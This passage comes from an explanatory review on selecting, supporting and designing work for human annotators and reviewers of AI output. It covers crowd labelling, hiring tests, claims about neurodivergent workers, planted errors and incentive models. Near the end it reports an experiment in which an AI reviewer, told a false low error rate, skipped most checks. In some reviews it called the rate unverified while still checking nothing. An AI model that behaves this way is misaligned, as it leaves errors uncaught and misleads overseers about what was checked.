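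An expert's opinion is therefore most worth paying for on items the crowd disagrees about. But the study used only one expert, so it can't establish who was right about those items. Specialists who labelled contested texts for Nakamura and colleagues also disagreed with each other.

The value of experience can depend on the task, as a comparison using German restaurant reviews shows. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) collected labels for the same 1,000 sentences from crowd workers, students, a language model and an expert. In the simpler task, annotators recorded what each opinion in a sentence was about and whether it was positive or negative. For "The soup was lovely but the waiter was rude", they would mark food as positive and service as negative. In the harder task, they also selected the exact words each opinion referred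 to, here "soup" and "waiter".

Crowd workers coped well with the simpler task, where their agreement with each other averaged 79 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the harder task it fell to 32, compared with 51 for students and 72 for the two experienced annotators who prepared the test sentences. Crowd workers often selected too many words or split a phrase into separate pieces.

Two of the students thought they had to label every topic, so they marked price and atmosphere as "neutral" in sentences that mentioned neither. Student agreement on the simpler task dropped from above 80 to about 51 in two of the five batches. This was a misunderstanding, not a lack of ability, and the researchers addressed it by adding a warning to the crowd workers' screen. A short practice round with feedback would probably have caught it too.

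### How poor labels affect trained models

Donhauser and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. LLaMA is a large language model, and MvP is a method that uses a smaller one.

| Task and model | Crowd labels | Student labels | Language-model labels | Expert labels |
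|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler task, LLaMA | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Harder task, LLaMA | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| Harder task, MvP | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |

On the simpler task, it hardly mattered who labelled the sentences. Even the students' misunderstanding did little damage, probably because three students labelled each sentence and the majority decided. On the harder task, expert labels led to scores 6 points higher than crowd labels with LLaMA and nearly 13 points higher with MvP. A developer who tried out crowd workers on the simpler task would have had no warning of this gap.

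Some of that gap comes from how the researchers produced the labels. They kept a label only if most annotators had selected exactly the same words, so labels were often lost when crowd workers chose slightly different phrases. The "expert" was one doctoral student who had helped curate the original dataset and who reviewed its existing labels, accepting 93% of them. The comparison is therefore between novices labelling from scratch and an experienced person checking existing labels. It supports giving difficult tasks to experienced people, but it does not isolate the effect of expertise.

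Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, examined whether the way annotators think contributes to poor data. They asked 73 Mechanical Turk workers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, then looked for signs of mental shortcuts, such as copying phrases from the passage, always listing the correct answer first, or taking the answer from the first or last sentence. Forty-nine of the workers also took tests made up of questions that invite a quick but wrong answer. Those who did worse on the tests tended to take more shortcuts, and the correlation was moderately strong.

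The shortcuts made the questions easier to answer without reading the passages properly. A model that never saw the passages answered 42% of all the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. Such models did better on questions written by the workers who took the most shortcuts. Copying and answer position were more useful warning signs than how little time a worker spent or how little text they wrote.

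Malaviya and colleagues also trained a model on questions from the third of workers who took the most shortcuts. It answered 83.4% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. That difference may overstate the harm from shortcuts, because the first model was tested on questions by the more careful workers, which more often required combining several sentences. The workers were also writing questions, which leaves more room for shortcuts than choosing a label.

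These shortcuts look more like a habit than a reaction to the task. Workers took them about as often with long passages as with short ones, and no more often after they had written several questions. But the researchers asked each worker to write no more than 32 questions, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of fatigue.

### Testing a hiring test for annotators

For jobs that resemble visual search, work-sample tests have better support than trait tests. In a work-sample test, candidates do a short piece of the job and the employer scores it against known answers. Scores on one search task predicted scores on a nearly identical task well, but scores on searches for abstract letters predicted X-ray inspection performance only modestly, and self-descriptions predicted it poorly. The evidence is weaker for text labelling and output review. The most direct support comes from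 the study of crowd workers, in which accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy much later well. None of these studies tested whether people who catch errors in nearly correct outputs during a half-hour test still catch them after three months in the job.

An employer could reasonably use a work sample now, since it at least measures something the job requires. But the sample needs to include the difficult part of the job, because an employer can learn little from an easy version, as the restaurant reviews show. Rejecting people for a personality score or the lack of a degree is much harder to defend than using a work sample.

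A proper validation study would give the test to real applicants and then hire some who did badly, because studying only successful candidates would underestimate how well the test predicts performance. The same applicants should also take the memory, attention and personality tests to show whether these improve the prediction. The study would need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 195 for a correlation of 0.2.

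The hardest part would be measuring performance in the job. To estimate one reviewer's hit rate to within ten percentage points, researchers need around 100 outputs with known errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer has to check about 5,000 outputs to encounter that many errors, and somebody has to establish which ones are wrong. A hiring test can avoid this by making half its items faulty, as Peltier and Becker did with their short search. The study would then have to show that people who do well on such a test also do well when errors are rare. It should report sensitivity and response threshold separately.

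Researchers should also compare each person's results at the start and end of long sessions, and repeat the comparison after several months. For ambiguous items, several experts would need to agree on which answers are acceptable, so that participants don't lose marks for defensible judgments. Employers should not rely on any scoring formula until it has been tested on a second group of applicants, since XRIndex explained less than half as much of the variance in sensitivity among new volunteers as among the original ones. At least some applicants should take the test under supervision, because an unsupervised applicant could use a chatbot to answer it.

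## Are autistic and other neurodivergent workers better suited to this work?

Some employers believe neurodivergent people do this work best. The term broadly covers people whose minds work differently from most, such as those with autism, dyslexia or ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that labels satellite images and other sensitive data for American government agencies, recruits neurodivergent workers. They make up over half of its staff, according to Axios' *Neurodivergent workers' AI edge*. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, claims that they outperform other people at labelling objects in photos because of their pattern recognition, puzzle-solving and deep focus, as Wyman reports in *AI startup seeks neurodiverse workforce in downtown St. Louis*.

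Melwood, a disability nonprofit and the company's training partner, credits Enabled Intelligence with accuracy rates "exceeding 95%" (Melwood, 2025), but doesn't say what counted as correct, which tasks the figure covers or how other people did on them. An accuracy of 95% would be impressive for tracing blurred aircraft but unremarkable for easy pictures. The crowd workers that Hata and colleagues studied scored about 97% when they described photographs. To support its claim, Enabled Intelligence would have to give the same images to its neurodivergent and its other annotators and publish how it scored them, which it could do because it employs both groups.

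Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because the company selects and trains its staff. Candidates typically take an online practice test in labelling and then attend a boot camp. More than 130 people had finished these boot camps by November 2025, and dozens of them went on to paid internships and long-term roles. People who have passed a work-sample test and training should be accurate whether or not they are autistic.

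ARLnow also retells Kant's story about new annotators who were picking out photos that showed at least 20% of a vehicle. Their trainer, who had 15 years' experience, told them to include close calls. One annotator objected that only 17% of the car on a slide was visible, and someone later measured the photo and found that the annotator was right. An annotator this accurate would be valuable on a project with an exact threshold. But the trainer had told them to include close calls, and an annotator who ignored that instruction would label borderline photos differently from everyone else.

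### Stronger claims in the trade press

PYMNTS's *How Neurodivergent Workers Could Provide Value in AI Training* goes further than the employers by citing research. According to the article, autistic annotators in a Temple University study showed "consistent logic" and less "context drift", but the study measured neither. PYMNTS also quotes a paper that found higher sustained attention and accuracy among autistic coders, but gives no sample size or scores.

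PYMNTS gives a different source for another quotation than an earlier Bloomberg story does. It credits the research organisation RAND with the finding that autistic analysts spot anomalies "at rates that far exceed peers". Bloomberg attributes almost the same words to Stephanie La Rue, then chief of diversity at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who was referring to research that the story doesn't name. The passage from RAND's report that appears in CSIS's *In a World Dominated by AI, Neurodiversity Matters More Than Ever* is much milder. It lists strengths that neurodivergent people often have, such as memory and intense focus, and mentions no rates.

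PYMNTS, citing the software firm UiPath, reports that autistic staff at a company called AutonomyWorks were 150% more productive at labelling than other workers. UiPath's *Neurodiversity took center stage at FORWARD VI* describes a pilot in which an AutonomyWorks team labelled invoices. It says the team excelled but gives no productivity figure. Without knowing who the other workers were and how UiPath measured output, nobody can tell whether the 150% reflects autism, practice or a badly chosen comparison.

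### Ten annotators at Temple University

The Temple study is the most directly relevant research, but it is small. In *Understanding the experience of neurodivergent workers in image and text data annotation*, Garrison, Singh and colleagues (2023) watched ten neurodivergent adults aged 18 to 30 do three kinds of labelling over Zoom. Seven said they were autistic, two had ADHD and one had both. Garrison's doctoral dissertation, *Leveraging AI as Assistive Technology to Support Neurodivergent Users* (2025), gives the detailed results.

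| Task | Result | Estimated hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Copying details from restaurant receipts | 61% to 96% of entries correct (average 86%) | $3.69 to $25.64 |
| Guessing a film reviewer's rating from 1 to 10 | Wrong by 2.5 points on average | $2.05 to $15.22 |
| Describing photographs | No single right answer, so no accuracy score | $1.95 to $14.02 |

The first of three findings the researchers reported was that participants gave diverse annotations that employers would find valuable. Diverse annotations are not necessarily accurate, though. One participant, shown a picture of a beach, typed the name of a resort they had visited. That answer could help a developer who wants to know how different people react to an image, but it would be a mistake in a dataset of what the image contains.

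The second finding was that some participants would earn less than the minimum wage. These wages were hypothetical. Garrison assumed that an average worker who answered every question would make $10 an hour, then adjusted that for each participant's speed and skipped questions. Five of the ten would fall below the federal minimum of $7.25 on at least one task. If the assumed wage were $15, only three would. But $10 was already high for crowd work, since an earlier study that Garrison cites estimated typical earnings on Mechanical Turk at $4.80 to $6.19 an hour.

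The differences between participants matter more than the exact dollar amounts. Averaged over the three tasks, the best-paid participant would have made $17.00 an hour and the worst-paid $5.38. The formula doesn't account for quality. The highest estimated pay for the film reviews went to someone whose guesses were off by 3.5 points on average.

Third, participants' opinions of the tasks matched how they did on them. They generally found the receipts easy, and the person who reported the most frustration also skipped the most questions (22). All ten said they found it hard to choose answers in the more subjective tasks. On the film reviews, the seven participants with autism alone were each off by more than two points, while the three with ADHD were closer. Garrison suggests that the difficulty may have been recognising emotion. One group had only three people, so this is only a hint, but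 it would be worth following up before assigning autistic annotators to judge a chatbot's tone.

None of this shows that neurodivergent annotators are more accurate than others, because the study had no comparison group. Garrison acknowledges this and recommends a comparison as the next step.

### Visual search in autism

The better evidence for an advantage comes from laboratory tests in which people look for a shape among other shapes. *Visual Search Performance Does Not Relate to Autistic Traits* (López Pérez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) summarises the early work. Plaisted and colleagues found that autistic children aged seven to ten were faster than others at finding a target defined by two features, such as an orange horizontal bar among blue horizontal and orange vertical ones. O'Riordan and colleagues found that harder searches slowed autistic children less than other children. In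 a later review, Kaldy and colleagues called the advantage robust.

Other studies found no such advantage. *Impaired Eye Region Search Accuracy in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorders* found that autistic children were no better than other children at searching for combinations of colour and shape, in a sample large for this kind of research. *Visual Search Performance in Children With ASD* (2026) followed autistic and other children for three years. The two groups performed similarly at first, but by the end the autistic children were faster and less accurate. In most checking jobs, the extra speed would not make up for the lower accuracy.

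If autism is the far end of a range of traits that everyone has to some degree, people with more of those traits should search better even without a diagnosis. López Pérez and colleagues tested this in 608 Swedish children aged 9 to 14, whose parents filled in a questionnaire about autistic traits. Traits had almost no correlation with search speed (0.03) and were unrelated to accuracy. The roughly 30 children with the highest scores were no faster than the rest. This counts against choosing annotators by their scores on such a questionnaire, though it doesn't rule out an advantage among people with a diagnosis.

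In the most recent test on adults, the autistic group was slower at visual search. In *The Impact of Perceptual Load and Distractors' Perceptual Grouping on Visual Search*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 autistic adults and 25 others to find the one odd shape among 6 or 12 symbols. On trials with an odd shape, the autistic group took 1.11 seconds on average and the others took 0.88. Both groups were right more than 95% of the time, so the task was too easy to reveal any difference in accuracy.

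Shen and colleagues think task difficulty explains some of the conflict between studies. As they read the literature, autistic people have little or no advantage when a target pops out from its surroundings, and tend to be slower when they have to sort objects into categories, such as animals among man-made things. An advantage might therefore appear in searches of intermediate difficulty. Shen and colleagues expected their own task to be in this range, but found no advantage.

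It may also matter whether people know what they are looking for. López Pérez and colleagues point out that their target changed from screen to screen, and that another study with changing targets found autistic children marginally worse than others. Even the favourable search results would therefore apply better to an annotator who outlines aircraft all day, and so has a fixed target, than to an output reviewer who must notice any kind of error. This is a guess, since a study of 97 adults that used fixed targets also found no link between search performance and autistic traits.

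### Attention in autism and ADHD

Many autistic people also have ADHD, and mixing the two groups may have blurred the earlier results. Seernani, Damania and colleagues (2020), in *Visual search in ADHD, ASD and ASD + ADHD*, separated them. They had 85 children aged 10 to 13 search for a foreign word in a grid of word pairs. Only the autistic children without ADHD, a group of just 15, searched better than children with neither condition. The children with ADHD symptoms, whether or not they were autistic, were less consistent from one search to the next.

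That unevenness is one of the most reliable findings about ADHD. A reviewer with ADHD could check most of a batch carefully but lose focus on a few items, so the errors they miss would be scattered through a shift instead of bunched at the end. But the search task lasted only four and a half minutes, and the children had been asked not to take stimulant medication that day. The results are therefore weak evidence about adults who manage their ADHD well and have chosen the job.

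A manager at Daivergent, which supplies mostly autistic annotators, said they "don't get that falloff based on repetitiveness", according to PYMNTS. If that were true, autistic annotators would escape the vigilance decrement, but Daivergent offers no data. *Autistic children at risk of being underestimated* provides the nearest support. It reports that educators noticed some autistic children concentrating on a search task for longer than on anything else in their school day. The autistic children found as many targets as other children, but took 2.6 seconds on average instead of 1.5.

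That observation is as much about interest as attention. A child absorbed by one puzzle might be bored by another, and the same is presumably true of adults. Testing Daivergent's claim would require a long session with planted errors and a comparison group. Shen and colleagues' experiment took about 20 minutes, and they did not report whether performance changed during that time.

### Why an average is a poor guide to one applicant

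If autistic people scored half a standard deviation higher than others on average, a respectable effect in psychology, a randomly chosen autistic person would still outscore a randomly chosen non-autistic person only 64% of the time. About three in ten autistic people would score below the non-autistic average.

*Serving Differently* (2026), a paper on autistic people in the Greek military, estimates that 1% to 2% of people may be autistic. At 2%, a pool of 1,000 applicants would include 20 autistic people. About four of them would score as well as the top tenth of the other applicants, a group of 98. An employer who hired only the autistic applicants would take on about 16 people who fell short of that level and turn away 98 who met it. Knowing who was autistic in such a pool would account for about 0.5% of the variance in scores. In Peltier and Becker's study, a search test lasting a few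 minutes accounted for 45%, though the task was very similar to the test.

The term "neurodivergent" covers too many different people to be a good predictor of how well someone will do this work. In Garrison's study, the participants with autism alone got between 61% and 94% of the receipt entries right. *Fair foundations* (2026) notes that the term can include anxiety, giftedness and the effects of a brain injury as well as autism and ADHD, and there is no reason to expect these all to affect labelling in the same way. Employers may also be counting different groups. Technical.ly's *Here's how Enabled Intelligence plans to build an accessible workplace* reports that just over half of the company's staff identify as having a disability, a group that is mostly neurodivergent but includes people with impaired sight or hearing.

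*Serving Differently* reports that the Israeli army, whose programmes inspired Kant, recruits autistic people for aerial analysis case by case. This is sensible because autistic people vary so much.

### Removing barriers

Employers have reason to change how they recruit even if autistic people are only as good at labelling as everyone else, because an interview that screens them out for avoiding eye contact still excludes good annotators. For her dissertation, Garrison interviewed autistic job seekers and the coaches who help them, and found that applicants often hid their autism in interviews. Coaches supported this, sometimes reluctantly. Hiding autism leaves an applicant with less attention for the questions.

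Enabled Intelligence has dropped its educational requirements and replaced the first interview with a test that candidates take in their own time, in a written, spoken, video or audio version. Candidates still have a face-to-face interview later, but they get the questions beforehand. This hiring process is the most convincing part of the company's approach because the test is a work sample. The process is also fairer to shy or nervous applicants who aren't autistic.

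Once people are hired, unclear instructions and time limits can make the work harder. Garrison's participants asked for clear instructions with visual examples, and several struggled when a detail was missing from a receipt, even though the written instructions told them to skip it. Garrison also cites a survey of 600 crowd workers with various disabilities, in which 43% had trouble with the time allowed for tasks. Slower workers who are paid by the item also earn less per hour.

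It is harder to set one rule for noise. Enabled Intelligence offers quiet areas and dim rooms, which some of its staff need. But one of Garrison's participants played something on a second monitor because "I don't like it when there's just silence", and another became anxious when left to work alone. Employers have to ask workers what they need, but workers who expect to be penalised for answering may not tell them. RAND found in 2023 that many neurodivergent people in national security keep their neurodivergence to themselves because they fear discrimination.

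### Opportunity or stereotype?

Jordan Wright, who is 25 and describes himself as on the autism spectrum, outlines hundreds of shapes a day, including Russian bombers, for Enabled Intelligence. He grew up fascinated by military aircraft and dropped out of college, and his last job was bagging frozen groceries. "This is the best opportunity I've got in my life," he told Bloomberg. On an office wall where staff had written what neurodiversity meant to them, one note read "SUPERPOWERS" and another "Difficult. Trying. It's held me back a lot."

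Daniel Wendler, an autistic psychologist, thinks neurodivergent people bring a useful perspective to workplaces that AI is changing, but warns against idealizing them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says neurodivergent workers will thrive*). A manager who idealizes autistic annotators may expect a gift for detail and be disappointed by someone of ordinary ability, or may assume that they never get bored and so don't need breaks.

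The flattering stereotype can also narrow people's choices. Kant has called labelling "repetitive" and "relatively asocial" work, and said that some of his staff had computer science degrees but were bagging groceries when he found them. Labelling was a better job for them, but still well below what they had trained for. When Bloomberg visited, pay at Enabled Intelligence started at $20 an hour, or about $41,600 a year full-time, with health insurance and a path to promotion. That is far better than most crowd work. But EconoTimes' *Palantir Lists Neurodivergent Fellowship as Karp Links AI-Era Job Prospects* (2026) reports pay of $110,000 to $200,000 for a neurodivergent fellowship at Palantir, a software company. The jobs differ, so the gap isn't evidence of unfair pay at Enabled Intelligence, but it shows how much an autistic graduate could lose if recruiters think of labelling first.

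Asked which jobs particularly suit neurodivergent people, the guest in EY's *How to enhance your workforce by tapping into neurodiverse talent* (2023) declined to name a type and listed finance, technology, marketing, customer service and human resources. Some neurodivergent people already hold senior posts. RAND's *In National Security, Autistic Employees Are in the Closet. Here's Why* (2023) reports that at an intelligence conference, after a RAND researcher announced a study of neurodiversity, two women introduced themselves as autistic senior intelligence officers.

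## Does redesigning the job help more than choosing different people?

An employer who cannot find better reviewers can change the work instead. The main options are to plant known errors in the queue, add a second reviewer, allow more time, change the pay, or let software decide which items people see. When people search images, some of these changes help about as much as hiring with a good work-sample test. Researchers have tested very few of these changes on people who check AI output.

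### Planting known errors

People miss more errors when they expect few, so adding faulty items should make them miss fewer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who looked for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary version, one screen in ten contained a T, and the students never learned whether they were right. In the other version, the researchers scattered 50 extra screens, called probes, among 250 ordinary ones. Every probe contained a T, and a red circle marked it after the student answered.

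With probes, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, and their false-alarm rate stayed at about 2% or less. Grouping the extra screens in the middle of the task, with a T on half of them, worked about as well. Either way, students took slightly longer to decide that a screen had no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

In two later experiments, students looked for a T or an O. Probes raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6% in one and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other. The probes helped even when students got no feedback on them, so they probably work mainly by making targets seem more common.

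The benefit depends on what the employer plants. When 80% of the probes contained one of the two letters, the hit rate for that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could be due to chance. Students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the commonly planted letter but did not inspect more of the screen overall, which may explain these results. By analogy, planting swapped digits in AI-written reports may make reviewers better at spotting swapped digits but no better at noticing a missing condition.

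Planted errors don't have to be identical to real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people found a rare tool more often if a different tool appeared frequently, but a frequent water bottle did not help them find a rare gun.

Planting targets can also cause many false alarms when targets are hard to tell from harmless things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planting as a replacement for the second reader in Australian breast screening. Volunteers, mostly students, searched images for fuzzy discs that imitated tumours and appeared in 4% of the images. In one arrangement, two people read each image. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to read planted images, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. In both arrangements, an image counted as positive only if two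 people, including any later reviewers, agreed.

Planting probably increased hits, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity (d′) was no better than with two readers. An easier version with letters gave only weak evidence of better sensitivity. The researchers therefore advised against a clinical trial. The result is less discouraging for an employer who can recheck each false alarm in a minute than for a clinic that would have to call back healthy women. The field experiment on blood-cell images found the same trade-off.

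### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same 16% of errors (40% × 40%). Together they catch 84%, compared with 60% for one reviewer. But if each also wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, and these mistakes are unrelated too, the pair will wrongly flag 19%. A third reviewer who settles disagreements would remove most of these false alarms, but would also dismiss most of the additional errors that the second reviewer helped catch.

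| Arrangement | Errors caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, and either can flag an output | 84% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, and a third settles disagreements | 65% | 3% |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain an error, and either of two reviewers can flag an output. The second reviewer reads all 1,000 to catch about five more errors, and adds about 88 false alarms.

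Even that is optimistic, because an error that one person misses is often hard for the next person too. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% in total. If both reviewers missed the same errors, the pair would catch 60%, no more than one person.

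According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, a pair of searchers missed no fewer than its better member did alone. The evidence is mixed, though, because Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect.

Reviewers who know different things should miss fewer of the same errors. In the study of dictated medical notes, doctors removed about half of the serious errors that the transcriptionists had left, perhaps because the doctors knew the patients. By contrast, a second programmer who also failed to think of back-to-back classes would have missed the fault in the timetable program.

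Adding reviewers also delays overload only briefly if the amount of AI output keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. He therefore favours limiting how much material enters review. The 30% figure is illustrative, but the same problem affects any remedy that requires people to read more.

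### More time for each item

A tight time limit can make people less able to recognize errors and less willing to report them. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-rays of bags, uncovering each image piece by piece with the mouse. Some had five seconds per bag and others ten.

People with ten seconds to judge each bag were correct 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those with five. With five seconds, the miss rate was about nine percentage points higher and the false alarm rate four points higher. Sensitivity was 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five. The longer limit added only 1.6 seconds to the average time for a correct answer, which rose from 3.2 to 4.8 seconds.

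The experiment may overstate the effect on ordinary work. When participants ran out of time, their answer was counted as "no weapon", so some unfinished searches became misses. They also had to uncover images with a mouse, which is slower than looking at them.

For half the bags, participants first received an automated aid's judgment, which was right 85% of the time. Nearly all the aid's mistakes were false alarms. Participants were right about 86.3% of bags with the aid and 88.3% without it. They were already more accurate than the aid, so its advice could do little to help them. The aid made them more willing to report a weapon but did not reliably change their sensitivity. With it, they also searched less of each bag that contained no weapon before deciding.

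Removing a tight time limit is different from forcing people to slow down. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that longer compulsory searches did not reduce misses in a difficult task. But Naito cites evidence from outside the laboratory that too little time does harm. Patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

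### Paying people to stay vigilant

Reviewers also need a reason to use the time they have. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon use an economic model, described by Wharton, to argue that motivating reviewers becomes more expensive as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out the reasoning formally and extends it.

Let p be the chance that the AI's output is wrong. A reviewer who checks nothing and submits the AI's answer will be right with probability 1 − p. If the reviewer makes an effort e, and so catches an error with probability q(e), the chance becomes:

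chance of a correct output = 1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Checking therefore raises the chance of a correct output by only p × q(e). If the employer pays a reward R for each correct output, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only when:

R × p × q(e) ≥ cost of the effort

Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $2, and catches 80% of errors.

| AI error rate | Increase in accuracy from checking | Reward needed for each correct output |
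|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 percentage points | $25 |
| 1% | 0.8 points | $250 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | $2,500 |

The employer has to pay this reward for nearly every output, because nearly every output is correct whether or not anyone checks it. Spot checks don't lower the expected cost, because a reviewer who can earn the reward on only one output in ten needs a reward ten times as large. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected cost grows at least as fast as 1/p. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost of more elaborate schemes based only on accuracy also grows without limit as p approaches zero, though perhaps more slowly.

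The proof assumes that employers cannot fine reviewers, and that reviewers care only about pay and effort. It also covers only pay for correct outputs. With a 1% error rate, a bounty of $250 for each corrected error would give the same incentive and cost about $2 per output on average. But the reviewer would earn the bounty only about once every 125 outputs, and someone would have to confirm each time that the AI had been wrong.

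Yin and colleagues propose a bonus that reviewers can earn more often. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks and pays the bonus when the reviewer corrects it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a $50 bonus is enough, because 5% × 80% × $50 = $2. The required bonus stays the same as the AI becomes more accurate. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot recognize the planted errors. It also cannot help someone who tries hard but doesn't understand the code.

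It is less clear how much real reviewers respond to pay or to better AI. The small bonus in the emissions experiment did not detectably change accuracy. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, developed an earlier model in which people make less effort as AI improves, and studied recruiters who used AI. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the results that the recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with an AI that was 75% accurate and 74.4% with one that was 85% accurate. Recruiters who accepted all the more accurate AI's answers should have scored about 85%, so laziness alone cannot explain why they did no better with it than with the 75% accurate one.

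### Sending people only the doubtful items

Reviewers would have less to check if software could flag outputs that were likely to be wrong. One method is to run several models and send people only the items on which the models disagree. Suppose three models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 10% wrong independently of the others. They would all agree on 730 questions and disagree on 270. A majority vote would be wrong on 28 questions, 27 of them among the 270. Reviewers would therefore read about a quarter of the items, and the majority answer would be wrong on 10% of those, compared with about 3% of the full set. The higher error rate should also reduce the low-prevalence effect.

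The method misses errors that all three models share. If the models give the same wrong answer to 20 of the questions, no reviewer sees those answers, and even perfect reviewers could not bring the residual error rate below 2%.

*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) uses disagreement between two models to queue cases for review. It warns that agreement does not make a label correct, and that a page's low priority is not evidence that nothing is wrong with it. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), on two datasets that translate English sentences into logic, orders items by one AI judge's verdict. Labels the judge accepted were substantially more reliable than the rest, so people can review them last. *ReviewMap* (2026) proposes using model disagreement to choose which labels of peer-review comments to inspect, but does not measure whether this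 saves time or improves people's decisions.

The items that models disagree on also tend to be the ones people find hardest. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, even specialists often disagreed about the texts that divided the models. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary items may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on these.

Software can also use a single model's stated confidence to decide which answers a person should check. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much human review 16 AI systems would need for a clinical audit. Each system answered questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated its confidence. Answers with confidence below a cut-off would go to a person. The researchers chose the cut-offs using 375 cases and tested them on another 375. Two of the systems, based on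 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate without review but needed different amounts of it.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to people to meet a 76% target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy after review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

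Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong. Both systems ended up well above 76% because Chatrath and colleagues added a safety margin and required statistical evidence that each system would meet the target on new cases.

No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that people would get 90% of them right, even though they would be reviewing the AI's least certain answers. Many confident mistakes would also have escaped review, since the figures imply that about 43 of the 264 answers accepted from Sonnet 5 were wrong. The method also needs a model that distinguishes finely between levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five levels, and the only cut-off that met the researchers' requirements sent every case to a person.

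### Tired annotators and AI reviewers

Software could also decide who gets each item. The system in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* ranks annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. Across five datasets, it led to fewer labelling errors than choosing by past accuracy alone, and slightly improved the models trained on the labels. But the study simulated the annotators and the effects of tiredness, so a system given their fatigue levels had a built-in advantage. Limiting long sessions at busy times has better support, from the airport study of real screeners.

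AI reviewers do not tire, but they can still skip checks. In October 2026, Lijo had a Claude model review briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. He had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The model could look up one line of a filing at a time. It caught 32% of the errors when he allowed one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

In Lijo's experiment with an understated error rate, the reviewer model missed errors because it didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%, and it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the model described the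 3% as unverified but still checked nothing.

A developer could prevent this by requiring all nine lookups, which is far simpler than keeping a person attentive. But every figure had a definite source to check it against, and many errors in code or medical advice don't. Lijo did not test human reviewers, and could not test the AI on errors the drafting model made on its own, because it made none in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, no errors got through whether the stronger model wrote the brief alone or a cheaper model wrote it and the stronger one reviewed it, but the second method cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

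Longer agent logs may give AI reviewers more to find. Wang and colleagues list independent judges among the controls that could have caught most of the 95 failures they studied, but nobody ran the judges to test this.

### Compared with choosing better people

The letter-search studies give the most direct comparison of redesign and selection, because Becker and Peltier worked on both and used similar tasks. Becker and colleagues report standard errors that imply a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points in students' hit rates. If scores follow a bell curve, an employer who keeps only the top half of applicants on a test raises the average hit rate by about 14 points (0.8 × 17) multiplied by the test's correlation with performance.

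| Change | Estimated increase in hit rate |
|---|---|
| Adding probes | 6 to 8 points |
| Keeping the top half on a short version of the same search (correlation 0.67) | 9 points |
| Keeping the top half on a test of memory, vigilance or attention (correlation about 0.29) | 4 points |

Planting targets therefore helped nearly as much as the best hiring test and more than the others. That test was almost identical to the job, which is rarely possible in practice, and the employer has to turn away half the applicants to use it this way. The planted targets in these experiments added between a fifth and a third to the number of items.

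Time limits can matter nearly as much as who does the work. In the experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the longer limit raised sensitivity by 0.85. In the study by Hättenschwiler and colleagues, sensitivity was 1.0 higher among selected, trained professionals than among students. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different procedures, but an employer who hires skilled screeners and then rushes them could lose much of the benefit.

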